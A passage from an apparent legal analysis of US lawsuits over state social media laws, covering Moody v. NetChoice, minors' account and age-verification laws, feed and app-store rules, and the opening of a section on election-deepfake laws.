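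Justice Kagan set out three steps for the lower courts. A judge must first determine which companies the law covers and which of their activities it regulates. The judge then decides which of those applications violate the First Amendment, and finally weighs them against the constitutional applications to decide whether to strike down the whole provision.

Texas's law, for example, bans viewpoint "censorship." Suppose Meta's rules forbid claims that vaccines cause autism. Meta removes a post making that claim from a user's feed and blocks the same words in a private message between users.

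HB 20 plainly covers a post that a large social network takes down from its feed, but whether it covers private messages is less clear. Its definitions seem broad enough, since "expression" means any perceivable communication and "censor" includes blocking. However, the law covers only services whose primary purpose is posting, and people do not usually "post" a private message. Meta's separate Messenger app may therefore fall outside the law. A message sent inside Instagram is harder to exclude because Instagram is a covered app.

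The next step is to apply the First Amendment. When Meta removes the post from the feed, it decides what its own compilation will contain, and the majority said that Texas probably cannot override that choice. Delivering a private message may not involve a comparable editorial choice, and a company that carries messages much as a telephone network does may not be expressing anything itself. If so, Texas could require Meta to deliver the message regardless of its viewpoint. The Court raised this possibility but did not decide it.

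The last step is to weigh the ban's unconstitutional applications against its constitutional ones. If curated feeds are most of what the ban regulates, the whole ban is invalid. If private messages and other lawful applications make up a large share, the ban survives the facial challenge, though a platform can still seek protection for its feed through an as-applied challenge. The Court did not say whether a judge should count services, users or individual posts. It acknowledged that the feeds might be the laws' main target and deserve most of the weight, but also that the plaintiffs might have focused on them for tactical reasons.

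The judge applies the same method to the duty to explain removals, but asks whether the explanations would unduly burden each service's speech. The duty could overwhelm YouTube even if a site with few removals could easily meet it.

### Why curating a feed counts as speech

The missing comparison was reason enough to set both decisions aside, but Kagan went on because she thought the Fifth Circuit had badly misunderstood the First Amendment and would otherwise repeat its mistake. The rest of her opinion concerns editorial discretion, a publisher's freedom to choose and arrange what it publishes, including material written by others.

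The leading precedent is *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974). Florida required newspapers that criticized a candidate to print the candidate's reply. The Supreme Court struck the law down because choosing what goes into a newspaper is an exercise of press freedom. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), the Court held that California could not make a utility include a consumer group's material in the newsletter it sent to customers. In *Hurley* (1995), the organizers of a Boston parade did not want a gay and lesbian group to march under its own banner. The organizers let in almost everyone else and had no very clear message of their own, but the Court held that the state could not force them to add the group's message.

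In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Court held that cable operators exercise editorial discretion when they choose channels, so a federal rule requiring them to carry local stations had to pass First Amendment scrutiny. The Court upheld the rule three years later. A platform may therefore lose even if a court finds that it exercises editorial discretion.

Other hosts have lost completely. The Court has allowed a state to make a shopping center admit students collecting signatures, and allowed Congress to make universities that take federal money admit military recruiters. In its view, neither the shopping center nor the universities were expressing anything by choosing whom to let in. A duty to host other people's speech raises a First Amendment problem only if the host is expressing something itself and the duty would change that expression.

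Kagan treated the curation of Facebook's and YouTube's main feeds as protected expression, like editing a newspaper or choosing who marches in a parade. Both companies publish rules about what they disfavor and write algorithms to enforce them, and she reasoned that this produces a distinctive compilation of speech. She considered it irrelevant that the companies carry the great majority of posts, because the Boston parade's organizers were also lenient in admitting participants. She did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do online.

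The majority also thought Texas's law, HB 20, would probably fail as applied to those feeds, even under intermediate scrutiny. Texas had always said openly that it wanted to correct the mix of viewpoints on the platforms. Under the majority's reading of the precedents, a state may want its citizens to hear a wide range of views, but it may not force private speakers to change what they present to achieve that. The ACLU of Florida's *Netchoice v. Moody* takes the same position, although the organization is not especially sympathetic to large companies. The majority said that many possible interests relating to social media would count as substantial, so a law about fraud or addictive design would be easier to defend than HB 20.

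### How much the speech ruling binds

Five justices agreed with all of this: Kagan, John Roberts, Sonia Sotomayor, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett. Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the method for facial challenges and some of the general principles, but thought it was too early for the Court to apply those principles to particular feeds.

Samuel Alito, joined by Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, called the discussion of the feeds "nonbinding dicta," meaning remarks that were unnecessary to the decision and that lower courts may disregard. Alito has a point, because the result would have been the same without it. But a trial judge has little to gain by ignoring instructions that five justices wrote for that judge's own case. Hinkle relied on them throughout his 2026 order and treated Florida's contrary argument as already rejected by the Supreme Court.

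Barrett joined the majority but wrote separately about facial challenges. She warned that each law covers so many kinds of service that a facial challenge "likely forces a court to bite off more than it can chew," as quoted in the Free Speech Center's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC (2024)*. She thought courts would give clearer answers in narrower suits over particular features. Thomas went further, arguing that facial challenges conflict with Article III of the Constitution, which limits federal courts to real disputes between parties. He also suggested that a state might treat platforms as common carriers, which must serve everyone, as railroads do.

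### Back in the trial courts

Eric Goldman, who welcomed the speech ruling, correctly predicted that a final resolution was "likely years away." In *Speech Nirvanas on the Internet*, Goldman (2024) also expected the cases to return to the Supreme Court.

In Florida, the trade groups filed an amended complaint on November 1, 2024. The state moved to dismiss it, and Hinkle denied the motion in May 2025 (WUSF, *Judge rejects Florida's attempt to dismiss lawsuit about 2021 social media law*, 2025). The trial date moved from November 2025 to January 2026 (Tampa Free Press, *Florida Social Media Law Faces Court Challenge In 2026*) and then to September 8. Meanwhile, the two sides completed discovery and filed several rounds of motions asking for judgment without a trial. At a hearing on June 8, 2026, Hinkle said a trial was likely unless he changed his mind about whether the trade groups could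 sue on their members' behalf (Dinzeo, *Tech challenge to Florida social media law likely headed to trial*, 2026).

Ten days later Hinkle denied summary judgment to both sides. A party gets summary judgment only if it would win even with every real factual dispute resolved against it.

Florida lost because its motion rested entirely on the theory that the First Amendment did not apply. The state argued that algorithms determine what users see, without human involvement. Hinkle answered that people write the standards, build the algorithms that incorporate them and keep much material off the platforms. He found it beyond dispute that such standards play a significant role in all six platforms covered by the plaintiffs' motion. NetChoice's *Another Blow to Florida's SB 7072* presented the order as the end of Florida's only remaining defense.

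That was a fair reading of half the order. On the facial claim, Hinkle agreed with the trade groups that the law is unconstitutional in substantial respects. But the Supreme Court requires courts to weigh a law's unconstitutional applications against its constitutional ones, and he had already held that this law covers more than what people usually call social media. The plaintiffs had not shown beyond genuine dispute that the comparison favored them. Hinkle did not specify which facts were still in dispute, so it is hard to tell what evidence would have satisfied him. Atkins (2026) reports in *Free Speech Fight Over Fla. Social Media Law Goes To Trial* that he sent the case to a September bench trial, which a judge decides without a jury.

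The Texas case has moved more slowly. The Fifth Circuit sent it back to Pitman in November 2024 with orders to build a fuller record on which companies HB 20 covers, how their algorithms and human reviewers moderate content on different services, and how much work the required explanations would involve. It also noted that the plaintiffs themselves had said three years earlier that no more facts were necessary. NetChoice and CCIA amended their complaint in January 2025 and again that August, when they were still asking Pitman to decide what the law covers before discovery began. The Clearinghouse described the case as ongoing at the end of November 2025 and lists no winner. Texas was not enforcing the law in the meantime, according to CCIA (2025).

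### How plaintiffs have adapted

The simplest response to *Moody* is to challenge fewer of a law's applications. In Florida, the trade groups added a claim that they labeled as-applied. It covered only their members' websites, and only when those sites "curate and disseminate collections of third-party speech." A footnote excluded messaging, email, ride-sharing and payments, the services that had troubled the Supreme Court.

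Florida objected that this was still, in effect, a facial challenge, and Hinkle largely agreed. Under a 2022 Eleventh Circuit decision, a plaintiff who argues that a law is invalid for a group that includes the plaintiff brings a "quasi-facial" challenge. The plaintiff must meet the facial standard to the extent that the claim reaches beyond the plaintiff's own circumstances. The trade groups had asked for a ruling that covered a class of companies and a class of activities, and Hinkle held that on this claim, too, they had not shown enough to win without a trial.

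A trade association therefore faces two risks. If it describes its claim in general terms, a judge may treat it as quasi-facial. If it details each member's product, a judge may rule that the members have to sue for themselves, as the Ninth Circuit did in the challenge to California's limits on personalized feeds. It is safer for one company to sue over its own service, with its own engineers as witnesses. But that company gives up its anonymity, and after *CASA* a victory may protect nobody else.

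Another approach is to argue that the law is narrow. NetChoice and CCIA's *Plaintiffs' Brief Regarding Texas House Bill 20* (2025) argues that HB 20 covers only a handful of social networks, and names eight that their members run: Facebook, Instagram, Nextdoor, Pinterest, Reddit, Tumblr, X and YouTube. It argues that the law's wording excludes email, marketplaces, payments, ride-sharing, direct-messaging apps and search engines. Texas's own lawyer had told the Supreme Court that the law would not cover a marketplace like Etsy. If Pitman accepts this reading, nearly everything the law regulates is a curated feed, and Texas has few lawful applications to weigh against any unconstitutional ones.

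Companies that challenge a law normally stress how much it covers, and the state replies that they are exaggerating. Under *Moody*, a challenger instead benefits from a narrow reading, as long as what the law still covers is unconstitutional. A narrow reading would be much harder to argue in Florida, where the definition covers nearly any online service of sufficient size, a contrast the brief itself draws.

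Plaintiffs also challenge individual provisions. The August 2025 complaint against HB 20 targets the viewpoint ban, the rules on notices, complaints and appeals, and part of a 2025 law that refers to these provisions, but not other sections. In another Texas case, in July 2026, the Fifth Circuit largely upheld an injunction against a single requirement, that platforms monitor and filter what minors see, while many of the law's other protections stayed in place, as Texas Policy Research's *Fifth Circuit Blocks Key SCOPE Act Provision* explains. The court relied on Section 230, so the ruling did not depend on whether filtering is speech.

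A vagueness challenge may avoid the need to compare a law's valid and invalid applications. The Eleventh Circuit has said that a law with no adequate standards is invalid on its face by definition, which would leave a judge no valid applications to weigh. That argument fits Florida's rule on political candidates well. The rule forbids platforms to use "post-prioritization" on candidates' posts, and defines the term as placing content ahead of, below, or more or less prominently than other content. Every post in a feed is above or below another one. Hinkle wrote that obeying the rule is "literally impossible" unless the platform shuts down.

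The state replied that the legislature meant chronological order. Hinkle said Florida's courts might rewrite the rule that way, but had not done so. He also thought the requirement to apply standards "consistently" was likely too vague, since a jury could impose severe penalties if it found two moderation decisions inconsistent. If a single platform had sued over only these two provisions, he wrote, he might well have ruled for it without a trial. But the same witnesses were coming to court anyway, and he preferred to hear everything together.

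### Does the rule protect legislatures or bad laws?

The main argument for *Moody* is that judges should not strike down what they have not examined. A suit filed before enforcement forces the court to guess how officials will use the law and how state courts will interpret it. If the judge blocks the whole statute because of its effect on Facebook's feed, the state may also lose rules for payment apps or marketplaces that nobody has shown to be unlawful. An elected legislature passed the statute, and a plaintiff with a real grievance can still bring an as-applied case. On this view, the burden is not unfair to the companies, because they chose the facial challenge and told the Texas court that they did not need more evidence.

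Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey* (2026) blames the Supreme Court for the fact that such a law goes to trial. This is a little unfair on the vagueness claim, which Hinkle kept for trial as a matter of convenience, but fair on the speech claims. Five justices had described the central problem with this kind of law and Hinkle agreed with them, yet two years later the plaintiffs still had to prove how the law would affect other services.

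The rule also encourages legislatures to draft loosely. A narrow law about newsfeeds is vulnerable to a facial challenge. If the legislature extends the same duty to email and shopping sites, where it may be harmless, the law becomes harder to strike down as a whole, even though its effect on newsfeeds is the same. *Reed* already gave legislatures a reason to avoid precision. As-applied challenges partly solve the problem, but each company has to pay for its own case or find one to join.

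States have noticed this advantage, even in cases unrelated to technology. In August 2026, Texas used *Moody* in a suit over its restrictions on drag performances. It argued in its motion for a new trial that the court had to allow discovery and another hearing because the Supreme Court had decided *Moody* well after the original trial. The Texas Attorney General's *Reply to Response to Opposed Motion for New Trial* (2026) says that refusing would be "reversible error." A state is entitled to defend its law with evidence, and the Fifth Circuit had asked for an adequate record in that case. But a state can also use the demand for evidence to make a suit slower and more expensive, which is harder on a small theater or nonprofit than on Meta.

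Whether an invalid law stays in force during the litigation depends on the injunction. Florida and the trade groups have kept to the terms of the 2021 order as the Eleventh Circuit narrowed it, even though the Supreme Court vacated that court's decision. Platforms there have had to pay lawyers, but have not had to carry candidates' posts against their own rules. In Mississippi, by contrast, the Fifth Circuit threw out the first injunction against the state's age-verification law in April 2025, because the trial judge had not done the analysis that *Moody* requires, and later suspended the second.

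## Suits against social media laws for minors

Most NetChoice suits now concern minors. Since 2023, states have passed laws that make social media companies check users' ages and get a parent's permission before a minor opens an account. Other laws restrict what a site may show or send to minors, such as personalized feeds and overnight alerts. The newest laws require app stores to check ages. Challengers won nearly all the early cases by relying on a Supreme Court decision about violent video games. Since mid-2025, appeals courts have more often sided with the states.

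### *Brown* and the first injunctions

In 2005 California banned the sale or rental of violent video games to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $1,000. Parents could still buy the games for their children. The industry sued before the law took effect, and in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) the Supreme Court struck it down 7–2. Antonin Scalia's opinion, for five of the seven justices in the majority, held that minors have substantial free speech rights.

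States may keep some sexual material from minors even though adults have a right to see it. California wanted the same power over violent video games. Justice Scalia refused because there was no tradition of restricting children's access to violence, which appears even in Grimm's fairy tales. He therefore applied strict scrutiny. California's studies showed correlation at best, and some of the effects were as slight as children making louder noises just after playing. Scalia called the law "wildly underinclusive" because it left alone other violent media with similar measured effects. It also let a child play the games if one parent agreed. Because many parents don't mind the games, he thought the law enforced only "what the State thinks parents ought to want."

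Laws on minors' social media accounts looked vulnerable for the same reasons. They restrict far more speech than California did, since an account gives access to nearly everything on a site. The states' evidence was again mostly correlational, and parents can already limit what their children do on phones and home networks. In Mississippi, Judge Halil Suleyman Ozerden relied on those controls as a less restrictive alternative, according to SCOTUSblog. In Ohio, Judge Algenon Marbley compared the state's law to banning children from the library unless they had a permission slip.

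These judges disagreed with the states about how much a legislature must prove before it restricts speech, and how closely the restriction must fit the harm. Few of them thought social media was harmless. Judge Timothy Brooks, who permanently blocked Arkansas's parental consent law on March 31, 2025, did not doubt that unrestricted access can harm minors.

### Age checks for sexual material

The states won their first big victory in a case about pornography, *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. In June 2025, the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a 2023 Texas law covering commercial websites on which more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. These sites must verify that visitors are at least 18, by checking a government ID or certain commercial records, and can owe up to $10,000 a day if they don't.

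The Texas law applies to sites because of their content, so the pornography industry argued for strict scrutiny. The Fifth Circuit had used rational basis review. Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, chose intermediate scrutiny. He started from a 1968 precedent that lets states ban the sale of material to minors if it is obscene for them. He reasoned that this power includes requiring proof of age, which is the ordinary way to enforce such a ban. In his view, the law burdens adults only incidentally, because their right to see the material doesn't include a right to avoid proving their age first. He also worried that strict scrutiny would endanger even ID checks at adult bookstores.

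Under intermediate scrutiny, Texas did not have to use the least restrictive means. It had an important interest in protecting children, and websites already used these age-checking methods. Elena Kagan dissented, joined by Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She pointed out that the Court had applied strict scrutiny to similar laws four times. She thought Texas might pass that test, but wanted the state to show that it could not protect children with a lighter burden on adults, who may fear that records of what they watch will leak.

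Other states have gone further than Texas. South Dakota and Wyoming omit the one-third threshold in Texas's law, so their laws can cover sites with much less sexual material. Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2026), in *6th Circuit Backs Ban on Ohio Minors Using Social Media*, cites a count of more than two dozen states with laws aimed at pornography sites and two states that require a device's operating system to collect the user's age.

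State lawyers also argue that if an age check is a modest burden at a pornography site, it is a modest burden at Instagram. But Thomas's argument in *Free Speech Coalition* starts from the premise that minors have no right to see pornography. They do have a right to see most of what is on Instagram, and the Court left *Brown* standing. The decision also hurt Ohio's defense of its consent law. Judge Eric Clay cited it when he refused the state's request for rational basis review, because that test is only for laws that do not implicate fundamental rights at all.

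### How long the laws stayed blocked

The table covers the main laws on access, consent, feeds and app stores. It shows how many months a court order blocked enforcement of each law when it would otherwise have been in effect. The count ends with the ruling that lifted the block, or on December 5, 2026 if no ruling has lifted it. An appeals court's decision often takes formal effect some weeks later, so a few laws were blocked for longer than the table shows.

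| Law | Enacted | First blocked | Latest appellate result | Months out of force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, parental consent | April 2023 | August 31, 2023 | State's appeal briefed in the Eighth Circuit, early 2026 | 39 |
| Texas, monitoring and filtering | June 2023 | August 30, 2024 | Injunction upheld, July 2026 | 27 |
| Louisiana, parental consent | June 2023 | December 15, 2025 | State asked the Fifth Circuit to lift the block, June 2026 | 12 |
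| Ohio, parental consent | July 2023 | January 9, 2024 | State won, June 18, 2026 | 29 |
| Florida, account ban and consent | March 2024 | June 3, 2025 | Injunction stayed November 25, 2025, vacated October 2026 | 6 |
| Georgia, parental consent | April 2024 | June 26, 2025 | State won, October 15, 2026 | 15 |
| Mississippi, parental consent | April 2024 | July 1, 2024, and again June 18, 2025 | Second injunction stayed, July 17, 2025 | 10 to 11 |
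| Tennessee, parental consent | May 2024 | Never | Denial of injunction vacated, August 28, 2026 | 0 |
| California, feeds and alerts (SB 976) | September 2024 | December 31, 2024, in part | Mostly for the state, September 2025 | 8 for feeds, 23 for overnight alerts |
| Virginia, one-hour limit | May 2025 | February 27, 2026 | State's appeal docketed, March 6, 2026 | 9 |
| Texas, app stores | May 2025 | December 23, 2025 | Block lifted, June 2026 | 5 |
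| New York, feeds and alerts | June 2024 | No ruling yet | None | Rules start January 25, 2027 |
| Vermont, design code | June 2025 | No ruling yet | None | Starts January 1, 2027 |

Of the eleven laws that courts have ruled on, trial judges blocked ten at least in part. The states have regained the power to enforce six of those ten, counting California's limits on feeds. The lawsuits delayed enforcement of those six by 5 to 29 months.

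Delaying enforcement is valuable to companies that make money from teenagers. A study in the Ohio record estimated that six platforms earned nearly $11 billion in 2022 from advertising to Americans under 18. But a delay may be worth less if the state can later collect fines for the months when the injunction was in place. Ohio's penalties reach $10,000 a day, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether an injunction protects a company from these fines if a higher court later overturns it.

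The count understates some delays. Louisiana had agreed not to enforce its 2023 law while the trial judge considered the case, so the law had still not been enforced when the judge blocked it in December 2025. On appeal, the challengers' prospects depend heavily on which circuit hears the case. The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits have all let states enforce restrictions on minors' accounts or downloads. Georgia won in the Eleventh because the panel thought NetChoice had not shown that it was likely to prevail, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Ga. Can Enforce Social Media Age Check Law*.

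A stay can quickly affect users. The month after a Fifth Circuit stay let Mississippi enforce its law, the social network Bluesky blocked access from the state rather than comply.

### How Ohio won

Ohio's law applies to sites where users can interact, build profiles, list their connections and post. If children are likely to visit, the site must get verifiable parental consent before making a contract, including terms of service, with anyone under 16. Ohio argued that it was regulating contracts with minors, as states have long done. It pointed to Facebook's terms, which disclaim all liability, require users to accept the jurisdiction of California courts, and let the company use members' posts and profile pictures alongside advertisements.

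In the Sixth Circuit, Judge Clay found that this was not enough to avoid the First Amendment. He wrote that platforms express themselves by curating posts and that a consent rule reduces their audience. He also held that the law was content-based because its factors for identifying children's sites include subject matter and music, and because it exempts news outlets' comment sections. Judge Kevin Ritz, who dissented, agreed with all of this, so two of the three judges applied strict scrutiny.

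Clay and Ritz disagreed about whether the law passed First Amendment scrutiny. Clay thought *Brown* was different because California had restricted a kind of content, whereas Ohio was responding to the effects of using social media at all, such as lost sleep and compulsive use. He also thought Ohio had better evidence than California had. Ohio relied heavily on a 2023 U.S. Surgeon General advisory, which cited a study of 6,595 adolescents aged 12 to 15. The study found that those who spent more than three hours a day on social media had double the risk of poor mental health.

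Judge Alice Batchelder, who voted with Clay to reverse, described two stronger studies from the same advisory. In one, researchers used Facebook's staged rollout at American colleges to compare students before and after it arrived. They associated its arrival with a 9 percent rise in depression and a 12 percent rise in anxiety. In the other, a randomized trial, people who deactivated a platform for four weeks felt better, and the improvement was about 25 to 40 percent as large as the effect of treatments such as group training or individual therapy.

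These two studies are better evidence of causation than a survey, but their subjects were college students and adults, while Ohio's law covers children under 16. The advisory acknowledged that most earlier research was correlational and that the results varied. Nobody tested this evidence at a trial, because the two sides had agreed to skip discovery and expert testimony. Batchelder partly blamed the companies for the gaps in the evidence, citing the advisory's statement that they give scientists too little access to their data.

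Clay Calvert, a free speech scholar, argues in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal* (2026) that the judge weakened *Brown* by accepting a "potentially significant connection" when *Brown* looked for a direct causal link. The criticism seems right. The judge also argued, as a fallback, that doubts about the evidence would at most create a factual dispute. But a factual dispute normally leads to a trial, and the court ordered judgment for Ohio.

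Ritz accepted that social media can harm minors but thought *Brown* controlled the case. In *Brown*, the Supreme Court assumed that violent games were a serious problem but still rejected one-time parental consent as the remedy. Ritz did not see how a single signature would help a teenager sleep or prevent bullying. One of the approved ways to give consent is to call a toll-free number, which does little to prove that the caller is a parent. Clay answered that parents' involvement itself reduces the harm, and called the requirement "a marginal burden." The burden is marginal when a parent consents, but a child whose parent refuses or never responds loses access altogether.

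Batchelder voted for Ohio because NetChoice had not compared the law's valid and invalid applications, which *Moody* requires. She did not join Clay's conclusion on strict scrutiny. Only one of the three judges therefore found that a parental-consent law can survive strict scrutiny, which makes the ruling a weaker precedent than its result suggests.

Critics also say Ohio's law will force everyone to prove their age. Elizabeth Nolan Brown warned that all Ohioans could soon have to show ID to use Facebook or X, and NetChoice makes a similar complaint. Ohio's lawyer disagreed, telling the trial judge that the law is "a self-reporting statute" under which a company need not investigate a child who lies. If the state keeps to that reading, adults in Ohio can stay anonymous, but many children will get around the law by entering a false birthday. Georgia's stricter law requires platforms to verify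 all users' ages, according to MediaPost's *Court Lifts Block On Georgia Parental Consent Law* (2026).

### Speech or product design

A state is more likely to win if it persuades the judge that its law regulates a product rather than what people say on it. Florida drafted HB 3 with this in mind. The law applies to platforms that many children use for at least two hours a day and that have features such as infinite scrolling, autoplay or push notifications. Children under 14 may not have accounts on them, and those aged 14 or 15 need a parent's consent. The law covers Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Snapchat, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Teen Social Media Limits Revived in Free Speech Lawsuit* (2025).

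Judge Mark Walker blocked Florida's HB 3 in June 2025. That November, the Eleventh Circuit voted 2–1 to stay his injunction. The majority thought the law was probably content-neutral, because it covers platforms based on their features and their users' habits, and that it would probably pass intermediate scrutiny. Judge Robin Rosenbaum dissented, arguing that the law effectively stops many minors from speaking online at all. Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban* reported that the court threw out the injunction in October 2026.

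Florida's rule for children under 14 is harsher than Ohio's law because not even a parent can override it, yet it received the more lenient test. Ohio's law received the stricter one because it mentioned subject matter and exempted the news media. The practical lesson for legislatures is to define the covered companies by what their software does.

California's SB 976 restricts "addictive feeds," which it defines as feeds that select or rank users' posts based on information about the user or the user's device. The law exempts search results, private messages and posts from creators the user has asked to see. A company may not provide an addictive feed to a user it knows is a minor unless a parent consents. From January 1, 2027, companies must also follow state rules for determining who is a minor.

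When Meta, TikTok and Google asked for injunctions in their own names, each explained to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California how its system builds a feed. First, the system excludes or demotes posts that break the company's rules, such as hate speech. Then it predicts the chance that a particular user will like each remaining post, comment on it or watch it to the end. A formula combines these predictions into a score, which determines the order of the posts.

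Judge Edward Davila accepted that the first stage is expressive, as *Moody* held, because people write the rules and the rules reflect judgments about what is bad. But SB 976 does not regulate that stage, and he thought the second stage expresses nothing. The companies argued that it conveys a message, roughly that the user will find these posts interesting. Davila replied that the feed was "merely a mirror" of the user's own interests. For example, a company recommends cat videos to users who are interested in them, whatever its executives think of cats. He also thought the engineers' decision to aim for engagement was not a message.

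Davila also rejected the argument that the law violates users' right to receive information, because minors can still search for anything on the site. He denied all three injunctions on August 5, 2026, but said further evidence could show that the provisions are unconstitutional.

Davila's distinction makes sense for a feed that only predicts clicks, a case *Moody* expressly left undecided. It is less convincing for Facebook and YouTube, whose main feeds combine both stages. Davila answered that one expressive part does not make the whole feed expressive. But he also emphasized that content moderation carries a moral judgment, and *Hurley* protected a parade whose organizers had no very clear message. He relied on Samuel Alito's opinion in *Moody*, which only three justices supported, for the idea that such feeds are "dumb pipes." The Ninth Circuit has described a spectrum from feeds that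 express a platform's own message to feeds that reflect users' preferences back to them, and where these companies' feeds fall on it is still open to argument.

Rulings on time limits have depended on what the limits cover. Virginia limited users under 16 to one hour a day on each social media service unless a parent changed the setting. A federal judge blocked that limit in February 2026, holding that the question was whether less restrictive alternatives existed, not whether the limit would work. California's SB 976 also sets a default of one hour a day, and Judge Davila let the state enforce it. Virginia's limit covered the whole service, including posts a teenager had looked for, while California's covers only the personalized feed, which Davila did not consider speech.

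A law that regulates design can still depend on content. In October 2026 NetChoice challenged a newer Arkansas law that would prohibit algorithms or design features that could lead someone to suicide, drug purchases, an eating disorder or a social media addiction, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026). Addiction might come from endless scrolling, but an eating disorder is more likely to be related to what the posts say, and a cautious platform would probably start by removing posts about dieting. Arkansas may therefore find it hard to describe that part of its law as regulating only a product.

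### App stores

The Texas App Store Accountability Act requires app stores to verify every user's age and get a parent's consent before anyone under 18 downloads most apps. The few exceptions include apps from emergency services and from the companies that run college entrance exams. News and library apps still need consent. NPR's *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores* (2026) reported that Texas defended the law as a regulation of commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection.

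Judge Robert Pitman blocked the law in December 2025, a little over a week before it was to take effect. He compared it to requiring every bookstore to check customers' ages at the door and get a parent's permission before a teenager could come in. The Fifth Circuit reinstated the law in June 2026, and on July 6 the Supreme Court declined to intervene in an unsigned, unexplained order. NPR called this "at least a tentative signal that favors the law." The signal is weak, because the Court had also left Mississippi's law in force even though one of the justices who agreed to do so thought that law was probably unconstitutional.

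The Texas law burdens more speech than Ohio's because it covers nearly all apps and all minors. Texas can reply that the law applies almost equally to every kind of app, which helps the state argue that it is content-neutral. Utah, Louisiana and Alabama have passed similar laws.

Adding users as plaintiffs does not always help. In July 2026 the Fifth Circuit upheld the trade groups' injunction against Texas's separate monitoring and filtering requirement, but threw out another injunction because the student organization and others who had won it lacked standing, according to Mealey's *Split 5th Circuit Affirms One Injunction, Vacates Another* (2026). A month earlier, the Sixth Circuit had ruled that NetChoice could not assert the rights of minors who use its members' sites. Minors who want to challenge these laws therefore cannot count on a trade group to sue for them, and may also fail if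 they sue on their own.

### Cases still to be decided

Two suits filed in November 2026 will test these arguments in the Second Circuit, which includes New York and Vermont. New York's SAFE for Kids Act restricts personalized feeds and overnight alerts for minors unless a parent consents. NetChoice is trying to block it before the rules take effect on January 25, 2027, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026). In California, Davila blocked a similar limit on overnight alerts in 2024 but did not block the limits on feeds. New York can now cite his August order on feeds, though that order does not bind judges in New York.

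Vermont's law, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, also imposes a duty of care based on how a site's design and use of data affect minors. *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law* (Sugue, 2026) reports NetChoice's complaint that the law requires companies to use "proportionate" methods of checking age without clearly defining the term. The law also has no safe harbor for a company that picks the wrong method. A judge could block the age-check requirement as too vague without deciding whether a website's design is speech.

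The Arkansas appeal gives the Eighth Circuit a chance to rule directly on parental consent. The *Brief of Amicus Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), joined by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Freedom to Read Foundation and others, supports NetChoice. These groups are concerned with users' access to speech, so the case against these laws rests on more than the companies' commercial interests.

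NetChoice is also preparing to take the Ohio case to the Supreme Court. In an October filing quoted in MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026), it argued that the law "restricts access to massive quantities of constitutionally protected speech." Its strongest argument is probably that Clay's opinion conflicts with *Brown*. One weakness of the case is that Batchelder and Clay gave different reasons, so the justices could rule on standing or on the *Moody* comparison without deciding the parental consent question.

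## Suits against election-deepfake laws

Election-deepfake laws restrict what people may show about candidates, so states can rarely defend them as product regulation, an argument that sometimes saves laws on minors' accounts. Under *Reed*, election-deepfake laws are content-based and must pass strict scrutiny. Federal judges have blocked one California law and one Hawaii law on First Amendment grounds, and a second California law under Section 230. Minnesota can still enforce its ban, but only because the first challengers lost on standing and delay.

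| Law | What it restricts | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | People who post deceptive election content, or parody without a label | Permanent injunction for three plaintiffs, August 2025 (First Amendment) |
| California AB 2655 | Large platforms that fail to remove or label such content | Permanent injunction for X and Rumble, August 2025 (Section 230), on appeal |
| Minnesota section 609.771 | People who share deepfakes to hurt a candidate or influence an election | Injunction denied, January 2025, and denial upheld, February 2026; no ruling on the merits |
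| Hawaii Act 191 | People who recklessly distribute deceptive election media | Permanent injunction, January 2026 (First Amendment) |

### Why lies are often protected

*United States v. Alvarez* (2012) is the main obstacle for states that want to argue that nobody has a right to deceive voters. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, told a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor, though he had never served in the military. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to lie about receiving a military decoration. The Supreme Court struck down the act 6–3.

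Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, refused to recognize a general exception to the First Amendment for false statements. The government may punish fraud, perjury and defamation, but those wrongs involve more than falsity, such as a victim's loss of money or reputation. Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan provided the other two votes but applied a less strict test. They thought Congress could write a narrower law aimed at lies that cause specific harm. Congress did so in 2013, with a law against lying about a medal to get money or another tangible benefit.

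Breyer also wrote that a campaign lie is more likely than most to change what people do, but that prosecuting it is especially dangerous because officials may go after their opponents. In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit struck down a Minnesota law against false statements about ballot measures, and in 2016 the Sixth Circuit struck down the Ohio law against campaign lies that had led to *Susan B. Anthony List*.

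A deepfake differs from a written lie because it looks like evidence. Judge Laura Provinzino, who presides over both Minnesota cases, accepted that people who would dismiss a written claim may believe it when they seem to hear the candidate make it.

### California's ban on deceptive content

In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan," published a mock campaign ad in which an AI-generated imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire." He labeled it a parody. Elon Musk shared it without that label, and his post drew more than 100 million views. Governor Gavin Newsom replied that manipulating a voice in such an ad should be illegal. California's legislature was already considering bills on the subject, and Newsom signed AB 2839 and AB 2655 on September 17. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls, says on its case page, *Kohls v.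 Bonta* (2024), that he sued within minutes.

AB 2839 banned knowingly distributing, with malice, altered election content that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record. The content also had to be "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning, or to make people wrongly doubt the result. The ban applied for 120 days before an election and, for content about officials and voting equipment, for 60 days after it. Anyone who received the content could sue for damages. Parody was exempt only if it carried a label throughout the video, in type as large as the largest other text on screen.

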